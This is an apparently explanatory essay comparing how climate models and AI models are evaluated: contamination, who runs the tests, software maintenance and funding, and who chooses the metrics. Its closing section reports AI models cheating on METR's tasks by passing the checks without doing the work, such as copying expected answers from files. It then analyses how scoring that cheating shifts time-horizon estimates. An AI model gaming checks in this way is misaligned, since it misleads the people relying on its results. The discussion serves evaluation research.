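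The rules depend heavily on developers' honesty. Developers declare their training data in a model card and attest that they used nothing forbidden. But the observations and the simulations that contain the answers about the future are public. A developer who trained on them could deny it, and the published protocol describes no way of checking. ClimateBench separately lists entries whose developers admit to using observations from after 2015. CMIP7 models whose developers used those years for tuning will appear with an asterisk, and results for periods that may overlap with training carry their own label.

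A test can also lose its independence more subtly, through repeated use. ClimateBench runs on ClimateEval, a diagnostic framework built on ESMValTool. Watson-Parris and colleagues hope that developers will use the benchmark's scores as targets, including in automated systems that propose and refine models. Their rules require developers to calculate the scores for comparison before any further tuning on the test data. But if a team sees its score, changes its model and enters the new version, the years reserved for testing have influenced the model even though they were never in its training data.

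New observations offer a better defence, because nobody can train a model on 2028 data before 2028. ClimateBench's developers plan to update the data and change part of the test each year, and they publish separate results instead of one overall ranking. These safeguards matter because model developers had a say in this benchmark too. Its team includes Stephan Hoyer, one of NeuralGCM's developers at Google, as well as people from Ai2, NVIDIA and several climate modelling centres.

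### Who tests an AI model?

AI developers often run the harness themselves, choose the settings and publish the score. An open harness lets others check the scoring code, but to reproduce the score they also need the settings and access to the same model. If a developer hasn't released a model, the developer's own scores may be the only ones available.

A developer's scores can differ widely from those reported by an outside group. OpenAI's best score for GPT-5.6 Sol on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 was 38.3 per cent, almost five times the 7.8 per cent that ARC Prize reported. Most of the gap came from OpenAI's changes to the memory settings. OpenAI also used only the public games, which may explain some of the rest.

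ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both harnesses itself, which prevented OpenAI from picking the best of several attempts but didn't make the settings independent. The higher score relied on memory features that OpenAI had designed, while the Standard harness discarded reasoning that the model could otherwise have used. As with ACE2's temperatures, an outside tester's choices can put a model at a disadvantage.

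OpenAI had a larger role in SWE-bench Verified, which it released, used to test its own models and later judged faulty. This is as if one climate modelling centre had supplied the model, the reference dataset and the judgement of the dataset's quality. For SWE-bench Pro, at least, an outside audit found a broadly similar problem.

Climate scientists can currently check more easily than AI evaluators whether a learned model was trained on the test data. Ai2 and Google have publicly released ACE2 and NeuralGCM, and the models' training datasets are known, so the Livermore team could report exactly where training and testing overlapped. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of a commercial language model, so they have to look for evidence in its answers. OpenAI did this when it got models from three companies to reproduce details of SWE-bench tasks from memory. A model that doesn't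 reproduce such details may still have been trained on them.

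## Who maintains the tools and who pays

Outsiders can check a public test only as long as its code still runs. The developers of the climate packages call them community tools. Maintaining one involves contributing diagnostics, keeping the core software working, updating the reference data, paying for computing and helping users. Dozens of people may contribute diagnostics while only a handful maintain the core software, so the number of contributors is a poor guide to whether a package will keep working.

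Each project divides the jobs differently. In this table, PCMDI is the Livermore group that develops PMP, and Climate Resource is a climate data company.

| Job | ESMValTool | PMP | REF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute diagnostics | Scientists at many institutes | Mainly PCMDI | The teams behind the packages |
| Keep the core working | A few people at research institutes | PCMDI | Climate Resource and the Netherlands eScience Center |
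| Update reference data | A small team and other contributors | PCMDI | Data providers, through obs4MIPs |
| Pay for computing | Users and their institutes | Livermore, and users for their own runs | Institutions that run ESGF nodes |
| Help users | A user engagement team | PCMDI | CMIP's project office |

### ESMValTool's contributors and its core team

The Earth System Model Evaluation Tool (ESMValTool) has more than 200 developers from over 60 institutes, according to its page in the research software directory of Germany's Helmholtz Association. By 10 May 2026, ecosyste.ms had counted 9,462 commits, or saved changes, in the project's public code, under 145 names. Two of those names belong to automated programs, and some people appear more than once. Valerio Lembo has seven entries because he saved changes from several computers. The figure of more than 200 could still be right, since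 ESMValCore's code is in a separate repository and people can give advice or review code without saving a change.

Five people made just over half of the commits. The work was even more concentrated in the year to May 2026, when automated programs made 55 of the 250 commits and 25 people made the other 195. Five of those people made 137 of the 195, or 70 per cent, while nine made only one each. Commits are a rough measure of work, because a commit can be anything from a spelling correction to a whole new diagnostic.

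ESMValTool's most active contributors work at research institutions, so they aren't volunteers in the usual sense. Bouwe Andela works at the Netherlands eScience Center, Valeriu Predoi at the University of Reading, and Manuel Schlund and Axel Lauer at DLR, the German Aerospace Center. In 2020, the project's *Contact information* listed eight institutes in the core development team, from Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain.

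This spread has helped the project cope with departures. Six of the ten people with the most commits overall made none in the year to May 2026, yet new versions kept coming out. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of ESMValTool*, nine people published the 16 releases from version 2.0.0 to 2.14.0, and nobody published more than three.

Funding is a weaker point. According to Helmholtz, several national and international projects support ESMValTool's development, but research projects end. The labels on proposed changes to the tool give some idea of the turnover among these projects. Contributors have labelled 17 changes for PRIMAVERA and 15 for EUCP, two European climate projects, and 18 for eWaterCycle, a Dutch project on modelling rivers and water supplies. In the year to May 2026, no proposed change had any of these labels, but 18 had the label for the REF. The eWaterCycle recipes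 still need repairs when a software library changes, even if no grant covers the work.

Activity has also slowed. According to ecosyste.ms, people and automated programs proposed 262 changes in the year to September 2024 and 211 in the year to May 2026. New issues (fault reports or feature requests) fell from 196 to 67, while the number of accounts proposing changes stayed about the same, at 25 and then 28. The slowdown may be a good sign, since mature software needs fewer changes, and some of the work may have moved to ESMValCore or the REF.

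### The less visible jobs

ESMValTool has separate teams for steering, science, technical work and users. When a recipe breaks, the technical lead team finds someone to repair it. Users can post questions on a discussion page, where the User Engagement Team aims to reply "as soon as possible", according to the project. That is reasonable for people with other work to do, but a modelling centre with a deadline can't count on a reply in time.

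The changelog has many examples of work on reference data. For version 2.8, Rémi Kazeroni extended the script for HadISST, a record of sea surface temperature and sea ice, to include recent years. For version 2.10, Romain Beucher of the Australian National University updated the names of observational datasets in eight groups of recipes, one of them with Andela. The old names no longer matched those in the ESGF archive, so ESMValTool could not download the data automatically. Scientists can publish papers about new diagnostics, but they would struggle to publish one about corrections like these.

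Users normally run ESMValTool on their own computers or their institute's. For the tests before each release, the team has scripts that run the recipes on the Levante supercomputer.

### Why ESMValTool retires recipes

A recipe can stop working because a library changes, because ESMValTool itself changes, or because a provider withdraws the data. Under ESMValTool's *Broken recipe policy*, the technical lead team asks the recipe's maintainer to repair it and check that the scientific output is still correct. If the recipe has no maintainer, the release manager lists it as broken, along with the last version in which it worked.

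If nobody has taken on the recipe after three more releases, the release manager deletes it and its diagnostic code from the current version. The documentation stays, with a link to the last release in which the recipe worked. The policy equates three releases with about a year, but the three after version 2.11 took about a year and a half or longer.

One recipe that survived, `recipe_carvalhais14nat`, is based on a 2014 study of the carbon cycle and needed three rounds of work in under a year to keep it running. According to ESMValTool's changelog, Predoi repaired its plots for version 2.8 and changed it again for version 2.9 because a new release of Dask would have caused a fault. For version 2.10, Kazeroni took it off the list of broken recipes.

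The programming language affects how many people can do such repairs. In 2019, ESMValTool began to support diagnostics in Julia, a language for scientific computing. Jost von Hardenberg wrote the example recipe and rewrote RainFARM, a method for adding fine detail to coarse rainfall maps, in Julia. He has made 326 commits to ESMValTool, but none in the year to May 2026. By then, the project's own description listed Python, NCL and R as the languages for diagnostics. It no longer listed Julia, although the Helmholtz page still did.

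Each additional programming language, even one much newer than Python, such as Julia, brings its own libraries to install and test, and the project needs someone who can read the code when it fails. If one person wrote most of the code in a language, the project may lose its only expert when that person leaves.

NCL is a larger problem because ESMValTool has far more code written in it. NCL was still the main language in the project's repository in April 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, but Python had overtaken it by May 2026. Predoi and colleagues name Python and R as the best supported languages. NCL scripts still take up the core team's time, and for version 2.10 Schlund had to make three repairs to how the scripts record provenance.

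Retiring a recipe makes an old result harder to reproduce. A reader has to install the last release in which it worked, with libraries from the same period, and even that fails if the data are gone. But leaving a broken recipe in the current version makes it no easier to run, and it takes up time the maintainers could spend on recipes people still use.

### PMP and the US Energy Department

PMP depends on far fewer organisations than ESMValTool. PCMDI develops it with money from a single programme in the US Department of Energy. PCMDI also supplies the reference data, uses PMP to summarise each generation of CMIP models, and offers modelling centres some help with installation. New users have to contact the developers to get the supporting datasets.

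Under this arrangement, the people who repair the code understand the metrics, and users know whom to ask. But one budget decision could affect all five jobs.

In its 2026 budget request, the Trump administration proposed cutting the Energy Department's funding for Earth and environmental system modelling from about $110 million to $30 million, Undark reported in August 2025. That funding covers much more than PMP, so the figures don't show how PMP's own funding would have changed.

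By the following spring, it was unclear whether the department would take part in CMIP7, or continue to store CMIP data and help set standards for their quality, Harvey (2026) reported in *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling*. A Livermore spokesperson could not answer questions before the article appeared. Paul Durack, who wrote the 2024 paper on PMP with 23 others, had left Livermore for a department of the Western Australian government, though Harvey does not say why. He told Harvey that US leadership in CMIP had been "quite diminished over the last 12 months at least".

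Work at PCMDI has continued, however. PMP reached version 3.4.1 by November 2025. In March 2026, PCMDI (2026) released a new version of CMOR, its file-formatting program, with changes for CMIP7. The study that tested ACE2 and NeuralGCM with PMP's methods also came from Livermore that year. The cuts have made PMP's future less certain, but there is no sign that they have stopped its development.

PMP's newest metric, for sea ice, arrived in version 3.3, and PCMDI describes all six later versions as technical updates. One of them moved the code for modes of variability to xCDAT, a newer library for analysing climate data. These updates could mean that the group has less time for new science, but they also show that somebody is maintaining the package, and a package needs maintenance more urgently than another metric.

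If the funding ended, anyone could legally copy PMP's code and maintain it, but finding people to do so would be harder. David Lawrence of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) told Undark that a climate model is useful only with staff who have the expertise to run it. PMP is much smaller than a climate model, and the REF's developers already know how to run parts of it, so taking it over would be easier. A new team would still have to learn why the code treats each dataset as it does.

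Lawrence's institution, NCAR, is also at risk. In December 2025, the White House announced that it intended to dismantle NCAR. The following March, NCAR told Harvey that it was operating as normal while it waited for guidance from the National Science Foundation, which funds it. Lawrence helped design ILAMB's scoring, so trouble at NCAR could affect ILAMB. CMIP counts ILAMB, IOMB and PMP among the US contributions to the REF, so US government decisions could therefore affect three of the REF's four packages.

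### What different organisations gave to the REF

The European Space Agency funded development of the REF's own software. Climate Resource led the work, with contributions from the Netherlands eScience Center. The US contributed ILAMB, IOMB, PMP and CMEC, plus the work needed to run the REF on ESGF. CMIP names the Energy Department as the other funder.

Several institutes, including DLR, Britain's National Centre for Earth Observation, the Science and Technology Facilities Council, and the Centre for Environmental Data Analysis, paid their own employees to work on the REF. This kept the project's budget down, so the budget understates what the REF cost. The institutes could also need those employees back.

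The European Space Agency also hosts CMIP's project office and pays a contractor to staff it, according to CMIP's *Project office*. Users can submit questions through CMIP's website, and the office finds the right person to answer. ESGF nodes publish the results, and CMIP has invited more of the large nodes to host copies. With several copies, the dashboard could survive the loss of one host, but somebody would still have to update the software.

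The software needs frequent maintenance. climate-ref had three releases between 23 and 27 October 2026, including the one that stopped the REF from reporting observed trends as a model's own. Without people to make such fixes, a wrong result could stay on the dashboard for months.

CMIP is looking for organisations to support the REF's maintenance and expansion, and a new scientific panel is due to oversee it. But Hoffman and colleagues expect future contributors to find their own funding. That may work for new diagnostics, because an institute that studies sea ice has a reason to pay for a better sea ice test. It has much less reason to pay for repairs to the database or the solver, which serve every diagnostic.

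### Who keeps the AI harnesses running

Maintaining AI harnesses involves similar jobs. It also requires constant work on the connections to AI models, because developers keep releasing new models and changing the services testers use to reach them.

Inspect has government backing through the UK AI Security Institute, one of its two developers. The Institute uses Inspect for its own tests, so it has a direct interest in keeping it working. Outside users benefit from this, but the Institute's needs may come before theirs. EleutherAI, a research group, relies partly on outside contributors to maintain its harness, such as those who rewrote its MMLU test after the dispute over the Open LLM Leaderboard.

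HELM lost its paid team and has relied on volunteers since June 2026. They can correct a scoring script for free, but adding a new model to HELM's comparisons requires somebody to pay for the model's answers to thousands of questions. The code may therefore keep working while the published comparisons fall out of date. Climate packages don't have this cost of adding a model.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

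In September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. The purchase does not give Nvidia control of the three harnesses, because other organisations develop them and anyone may copy their code. But many tests rely on datasets that Hugging Face hosts. In EleutherAI's harness, for example, the `dataset_path` line of a task file usually points to a dataset on Hugging Face's servers. If Hugging Face removed that dataset or restricted access, the test would stop working until someone supplied another copy.

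Nvidia has commercial reasons to leave the service open. People who download open models need chips to run them, and many would go elsewhere if access became difficult. A gradual change is more likely than a sudden closure. Hugging Face also develops Transformers, the library that Pape and colleagues used as the standard for comparing other inference engines. Nvidia could put more effort into making Transformers work well on its own chips than on a competitor's, and testers with other hardware might then find it slower or less reliable.

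The purchase also creates a conflict of interest, because Nvidia develops its own AI models. If Hugging Face revived its leaderboard, it would rank its owner's models against those of competitors. Testers could reduce that problem by publishing their settings and the models' answers.

Keeping a dated copy of each dataset, with a hash to identify it, would protect against most of the practical risks. Climate scientists have an advantage because several institutions in different countries hold CMIP data. Even so, Harvey describes the Energy Department's store as one of just a few global repositories, so losing one would matter.

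### Paid staff or many contributors?

The best argument for paid staff is that with them, maintenance doesn't have to wait until someone has spare time. Paid developers also built the first full version of the REF within a year of starting to program it. Scientists contributing in their spare time could hardly have worked that fast, and they have little to gain professionally from updating dataset names.

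Paid teams can also disappear quickly, as HELM's did. PMP's could too if one programme in one department lost its budget. ESMValTool is safer in this respect because its contributors work for institutes in several countries. Together they also know more about the science, from monsoons to the stratosphere, than any small central team could. But nobody can require a contributor to stay, and much may depend on one person, as with ESMValTool's Julia code.

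Maintenance is difficult to fund because those who don't contribute also benefit. US modelling groups supplied about 1 petabyte of data to CMIP's last phase and gained access to about 15, according to Harvey. Similarly, a country that pays for one programmer gets software that many others help to improve. The same software is available to countries that pay for nobody, so each funder has a reason to leave the cost to the others.

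The most secure arrangement would be a small paid team spread over several institutions with different funders, supported by scientists who write and review the diagnostics. ESMValTool comes closest, though much of its money comes from temporary projects. A dispersed team has to agree on priorities across institutions and time zones, and that effort may not be worthwhile for a package as small as PMP. A simpler safeguard would be for at least one person outside Livermore to have a full copy of PMP's reference data and know how to publish a release.

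## Who decides what is measured

A package can only measure what somebody has written code for. For the REF, a small group of scientists chose from the diagnostics available in existing packages, and the REF runs the chosen ones on every CMIP7 simulation that meets its rules. Its developers expect modelling centres to use the results to improve their models, IPCC authors to use them in assessments, and regional researchers to use them to decide which models to study. All of these people may overlook a quantity that the scientists left out.

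### How the task team drew up the list

CMIP recruited its Model Benchmarking Task Team through an open call in 2022. It names 14 people who served between then and the end of 2024, when the first list of diagnostics came out. Five worked in the United States, five in Europe, and one each in Canada, China, Australia and Cameroon. Some of them also worked on the packages, so they knew what the code could do but also had reason to judge it favorably. Birgit Hassler has contributed to ESMValTool, Jiwoo Lee to PMP and Forrest Hoffman to ILAMB.

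The team drew on four surveys, which Hoffman and colleagues describe:

| Date | Audience | Subject | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 | CMIP community | Experience of CMIP6 | not given |
| 7–17 May 2024 | Scientific and technical leads at modelling centres, CMIP mailing lists, social media | Design of the framework | 152 |
| June 2024 | Modelling centres | Tools in use, interest in running the framework, willingness to share early output | not given |
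| September 2024 | Modellers, modelling centres, providers of reference data and data infrastructure | Which diagnostics to include first | 53 |

Respondents to the 2022 survey called for open evaluation tools that would run alongside the archive, which is roughly what the REF became. The 152 people who answered in May 2024 made more detailed suggestions, asking for several packages instead of one, clear records of where the data came from, and a way to track known errors. Some wanted the framework to accept output that centres had not put through CMOR, perhaps by using AI to reformat it. The REF's developers left the formatting to the centres.

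Only the September survey asked which diagnostics should come first, and it drew about a third as many responses as the one on design. Hoffman and colleagues say that the final list combined the survey results with the task team's own suggestions, but they give no rule for weighing the two. With 53 responses, a strict vote might have been a bad idea, since a few replies from one field could have pushed another field's diagnostics off the list.

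The team also changed the list because of a session it held with Earth observation scientists at a European Space Agency meeting in October 2024. It added two new diagnostics for clouds and included ozone measures in existing ones. People who produce satellite records have an interest in seeing them used, and their agency was helping to pay for the REF. They also know better than most modellers which records are long and accurate enough to evaluate models.

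On 5 December 2024, the Model Benchmarking Task Team published its choices in the *CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track Diagnostics list for the Rapid Evaluation Framework*, which it says it compiled after "extensive community consultation". That description fits how the team designed the framework, but it consulted much less widely on what to measure.

### What practical limits decided

The task team started with a more ambitious plan than the REF. CMIP's *Model Benchmarking Task Team meet to advance rapid evaluation tool* describes a workshop in Germany in May 2024, where members imagined a system that would run "society-relevant" diagnostics on demand and deliver the results to scientists, people who study climate impacts and interested members of the public. They also worked out a "minimum option" that could be ready for the Assessment Fast Track, and CMIP built the REF on that plan. An anonymous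 referee of the REF paper, in comments that Hoffman (2026) answered, also described the REF's main aim as providing "a minimum set of diagnostics".

To save time, the team used packages that were already mature, open source and broad enough to cover all five realms. It postponed any diagnostic that none of these packages could calculate, so the first version omits ocean heat content.

The ocean has absorbed about nine-tenths of the extra heat that greenhouse gases have trapped, so this is a serious gap. The REF does check sea surface temperature and saltiness, but a model could get the surface about right while storing too much or too little heat below it.

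The other two omitted diagnostics concerned impacts and adaptation. One would have measured large waves in the atmospheric circulation, which can hold a heatwave or a rainy spell in place. The other would have shown how much runs of the same model differ. Before dropping them, the team consulted the leaders of the CMIP group that requests data for impacts research and the co-chairs of an advisory board that represents people who work on climate impacts and services. Both groups agreed, but they had little choice because the packages could not run the diagnostics.

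The decision to use only monthly averages also favours some users over others. Suppose two models each simulate 90 millimetres of rain in a 30-day month, one with 3 millimetres every day and the other with all 90 in one afternoon. Both average 3 millimetres a day. That average may be enough for a researcher studying the annual flow of a large river, but an engineer designing storm drains needs to know how much rain falls in a short time.

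When two packages overlapped, the team preferred the method that needed fewer variables. This helps small centres, because their models can be included in the comparison with less published output, but a method that needs less data isn't necessarily the better measure.

The team also moved some diagnostics between realms. For example, the diagnostic for the spurious second band of tropical rain is listed under the ocean rather than the atmosphere, because the REF calculates it with the El Niño diagnostics.

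### Who was not asked

Hoffman and colleagues say that the REF's main use is to inform people who analyse climate data and assess impacts. The September survey on diagnostics went to people who build models or supply data. It was therefore not aimed mainly at these users, although some modellers also study impacts, and the advisory board gave impacts researchers an indirect voice.

City planners, farmers' organisations and insurers were even less involved in the process. One member of the early task team, Luke Madaus, worked for Jupiter Intelligence, which sells analyses of climate risk, so he probably knew something about what paying customers ask for. He left in 2024.

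The team's membership was also geographically uneven, although at the May workshop Hassler had hoped for a system that would let "people all around the world" contribute to climate research. Before 2025, the team's only African member was Wilfried Pokam Mba of the University of Yaoundé I, in Cameroon. Demiso Daba Dugassa of Arba Minch University in Ethiopia joined in 2025, after the team had published its list. He is the only one of the 16 current members in Africa, and none works in South America.

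The list may still cover what matters to those regions. It includes measures of the monsoon, for example, on which much of Africa and Asia depends. But a scientist in the Sahel might have put more weight on dry spells within the rainy season, which monthly averages can hide. The survey went out partly through mailing lists, so people who weren't on them were less likely to hear about it.

However, asking more people might not have produced agreement. Regional researchers often use a few global models to drive a finer model of their own area, a process called downscaling. *Metrics, Benchmarks and Credibility of Model Output and Data* (Hoffman, Ullrich and Bader, August 2024) reports on a session at a US Energy Department meeting that called for more metrics for choosing those global models but left open whether the community could agree on what the metrics should be.

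### The panel that is due to take over

CMIP's parent organisation, the World Climate Research Programme, plans to give these decisions to a permanent panel. According to CMIP's *Open call for new panel to govern the Climate* (2026), the panel will have two co-chairs and up to 13 other members. It will publish criteria for admitting packages, diagnostics, metrics and reference datasets, and control changes to the diagnostics already in the REF.

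The panel could also reverse the order in which the first version took shape, by endorsing diagnostics before they can be run. It will be able to endorse one for which suitable observations don't exist yet, to show what scientists need. Observations of ocean heat already exist, so an endorsement might persuade somebody to write the code. But it would come with no funding, and panel members are unpaid.

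Some members of the task team helped to build the REF and its packages. To avoid conflicts of interest, CMIP also expects members of the new panel not to do this work. Developers can instead apply to lead a separate operations team.

The panel may do less for users outside climate science. Applicants must be employed by an organisation and have a postgraduate qualification or equivalent experience in areas such as climate modelling and reference data. The call does seek a specialist in impacts and adaptation, and it reserves a seat for the international downscaling project CORDEX. The advisory board that agreed to drop the two impacts diagnostics has no reserved seat, although other groups may request one.

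Applications for the panel closed on 14 August 2026, and CMIP planned a first meeting in September. On 23 September, CMIP's page on the REF still described the panel as planned for that year. Until the panel starts work, people can propose diagnostics on a public ideas board. IPCC chapter authors have their own section of the board, which is reasonable given their deadlines but gives them a more visible route than other users have.

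### Does choosing a metric mean choosing whose questions matter?

Philosophers of science have debated a more general form of this problem. Wendy Parker argues that scientists should not ask whether a climate model is good in general, but whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. On her view, adequacy depends on who will use the model and how, as well as on how closely it resembles the real climate. Applied to the choice of metrics, the argument goes like this:

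1. No climate model is right about everything, so a model can only be adequate for some purposes.
2. A metric is evidence of adequacy only for purposes that depend on what it measures.
3. Any practical list leaves some metrics out, so it serves some purposes better than others.
4. Climate physics cannot determine which purposes deserve priority.
5. Whoever chooses the list therefore favours some people's questions over others, whether or not they mean to.

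Few climate scientists would dispute the first two steps. The third is weaker for basic diagnostics, because they matter for many purposes. A model that gets the global energy balance badly wrong is suspect for drought, sea level and crop yields alike, so a list that starts with the basics serves nearly everyone to some extent. The REF has many diagnostics of this kind. The argument is stronger for more detailed diagnostics, where choosing Arctic ice helps different people than choosing Sahel rainfall does.

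Parker and Eric Winsberg took the point further in *Values and evidence* (2018), which is about how scientists develop models. Suppose a centre has money to improve either its sea ice or its tropical rainfall, and chooses sea ice because its government cares about Arctic shipping. Years later, someone uses the model to estimate the chance of a drought in Kenya. The estimate includes rainfall errors that the centre might have fixed if its priorities had been different. Parker and Winsberg argue that scientists often can't correct for this influence, because they don't know what the model would have shown if its developers had cared more about something else.

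They don't accuse anyone of wishful thinking. The centre in the example did not know whether the rainfall errors it had neglected would make a drought look more or less likely, so it could not have steered the estimate towards an answer it wanted.

The REF could have a similar effect, because centres can use it while they develop a model. If the dashboard shows sea ice but not ocean heat, a team with limited time has one more reason to work on sea ice.

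### Replies to the argument

Parker herself had objected to an earlier version of Winsberg's argument, pointing out that modellers often choose for practical reasons, such as cost or the code they already have, and not because of their social values. The history of the REF supports her. Ocean heat content came off the list because the code was missing and the deadline was close, not because anyone wanted to play down ocean warming.

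But ESMValTool, PMP and ILAMB contain the diagnostics that earlier scientists found interesting and earlier funders supported, so a team that uses the existing code for practical reasons still carries those priorities forward. It also makes no difference to the engineer with the storm drains whether the team left out daily rainfall on principle or for lack of time.

Another reply is to publish many metrics without an overall ranking and let users decide which ones matter. Hoffman and colleagues take this approach. They write that they do not intend the scores to separate good models from bad ones, and they ask researchers to look at the maps and plots behind the scores.

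Letting users weight the metrics themselves is probably the best available answer, especially since a change in weights can reverse a ranking. It moves much of the judgement to people who know what they need, though they can only choose among the metrics on the dashboard. A user can ignore sea ice and concentrate on rainfall, but can't give extra weight to hourly rainfall if the REF never calculates it.

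Scientists can also reply, correctly, that each result is a fact, whatever led someone to calculate it. If a model loses 1.7 million square kilometres of September ice per degree of warming, that number is the same for a shipping company and a conservation group. Values in the choice of metrics therefore don't make the measurements a matter of taste. Hoffman and colleagues describe the REF as providing "objective measures of model performance", which is right in the sense that every model faces the same calculation, but this doesn't show that the choice of metrics is neutral.

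### How a test gets into an AI harness

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the task team, and how a test becomes standard depends on the harness. Biderman and colleagues call EleutherAI's harness "intentionally non-opinionated" about what to evaluate. Users can write a task file for any benchmark and run it without anyone's permission.

But the maintainers must approve a task before it enters the shared collection. EleutherAI's checklist for new tasks covers whether the benchmark already exists in the research literature, whether the contributor has cited the original paper, and whether they have compared the new version with any official code. These checks help prevent the kind of confusion that arose over MMLU. They also make it easier to add a test that already has a paper than one that a teacher or nurse has devised.

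The maintainers have firmer opinions about how to run a test. They first follow the agreed practice of people who train models, then a clear official version from the benchmark's creators, then the agreed practice of people who mainly evaluate models. If there is no agreement, they choose from the versions in common use, preferring those in papers by model developers.

Model developers therefore have more influence over a test's settings than the people who wrote it. Biderman and colleagues give three reasons for allowing this. Developers often learn first how best to test a new kind of model, because they have it before anyone else. They are also harder to persuade than evaluators, and they are so influential that many users would copy them anyway. The first reason concerns the quality of the test, while the other two concern the developers' power. The equivalent in climate science would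 be to let modelling centres overrule satellite teams on how to use satellite data.

Inspect Evals, the collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's harness, has been more selective about subjects. Its 2025 contribution guide favoured established tests from credible sources, tests that the best models had not yet mastered, and tasks that require a model to act rather than answer simple questions. Those preferences suit a government body that wants early warning of dangerous abilities. They might give low priority to a test of whether a model can explain a benefits letter clearly in Welsh, even though such a test could matter to far more people.

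A public leaderboard can have even more influence than a harness. Biderman and colleagues write that the Open LLM Leaderboard's choice of benchmarks and settings effectively defined what "good" meant for many developers of open models. Some developers trained their models to match the exact format of the test, down to the symbols separating the parts of a prompt, which could raise a model's ranking without adding to its knowledge.

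They also describe what might have happened if the lettered format for multiple-choice questions had been standard from the beginning. GPT-NeoX-20B can barely use that format, so it would have looked almost worthless. Researchers might then have blamed the Pile, the text collection EleutherAI had trained it on, and spent months looking for faults in sound data.

Developers make the last choice when they decide which results to announce. Biderman and colleagues say of evaluations that "they are advertisements" as well as scorecards, and that commercial pressure encourages companies to pick flattering tasks. A climate centre has less freedom, because the REF calculates every diagnostic that the published data allow. The centre could still avoid an embarrassing result by withholding a variable, but readers could see the gap.

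### When cheating changes the score

After everyone agrees on the tasks, somebody still has to decide what counts as success. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

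A model cheats when it passes the check without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the expected answer in a file and copying it. To see why the treatment of such attempts matters so much, it helps to know how a time horizon comes out of a list of passes and failures. METR fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

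where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success declines. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In an invented example, β is 0.5 and a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
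| Count as failure | 4 of 10 | about 7 hours |
| Leave out | 4 of 7 | about 28 hours |
| Count as success | 7 of 10 | about 87 hours |

The model did the same things in each case. Its success rate less than doubles from the first row to the last, but its time horizon grows twelvefold. This happens because the curve is shallow, so a small rise in the success rate moves the halfway point a long way.

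An employer who wants to know how much work a model can do properly would count cheating as failure, since a copied answer is no use on a real job. Someone worried about what a model might do to reach a goal has reason to look at the higher figures too, because finding a way around the check can take skill. Leaving out attempts where the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. If it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, the result will be too high.

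METR doesn't regard its June estimates as robust, and has said that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Better tasks would reduce the uncertainty, but testers would still have to decide how to score cheating. The Livermore team had to make a similar decision about the NeuralGCM runs that broke down early.
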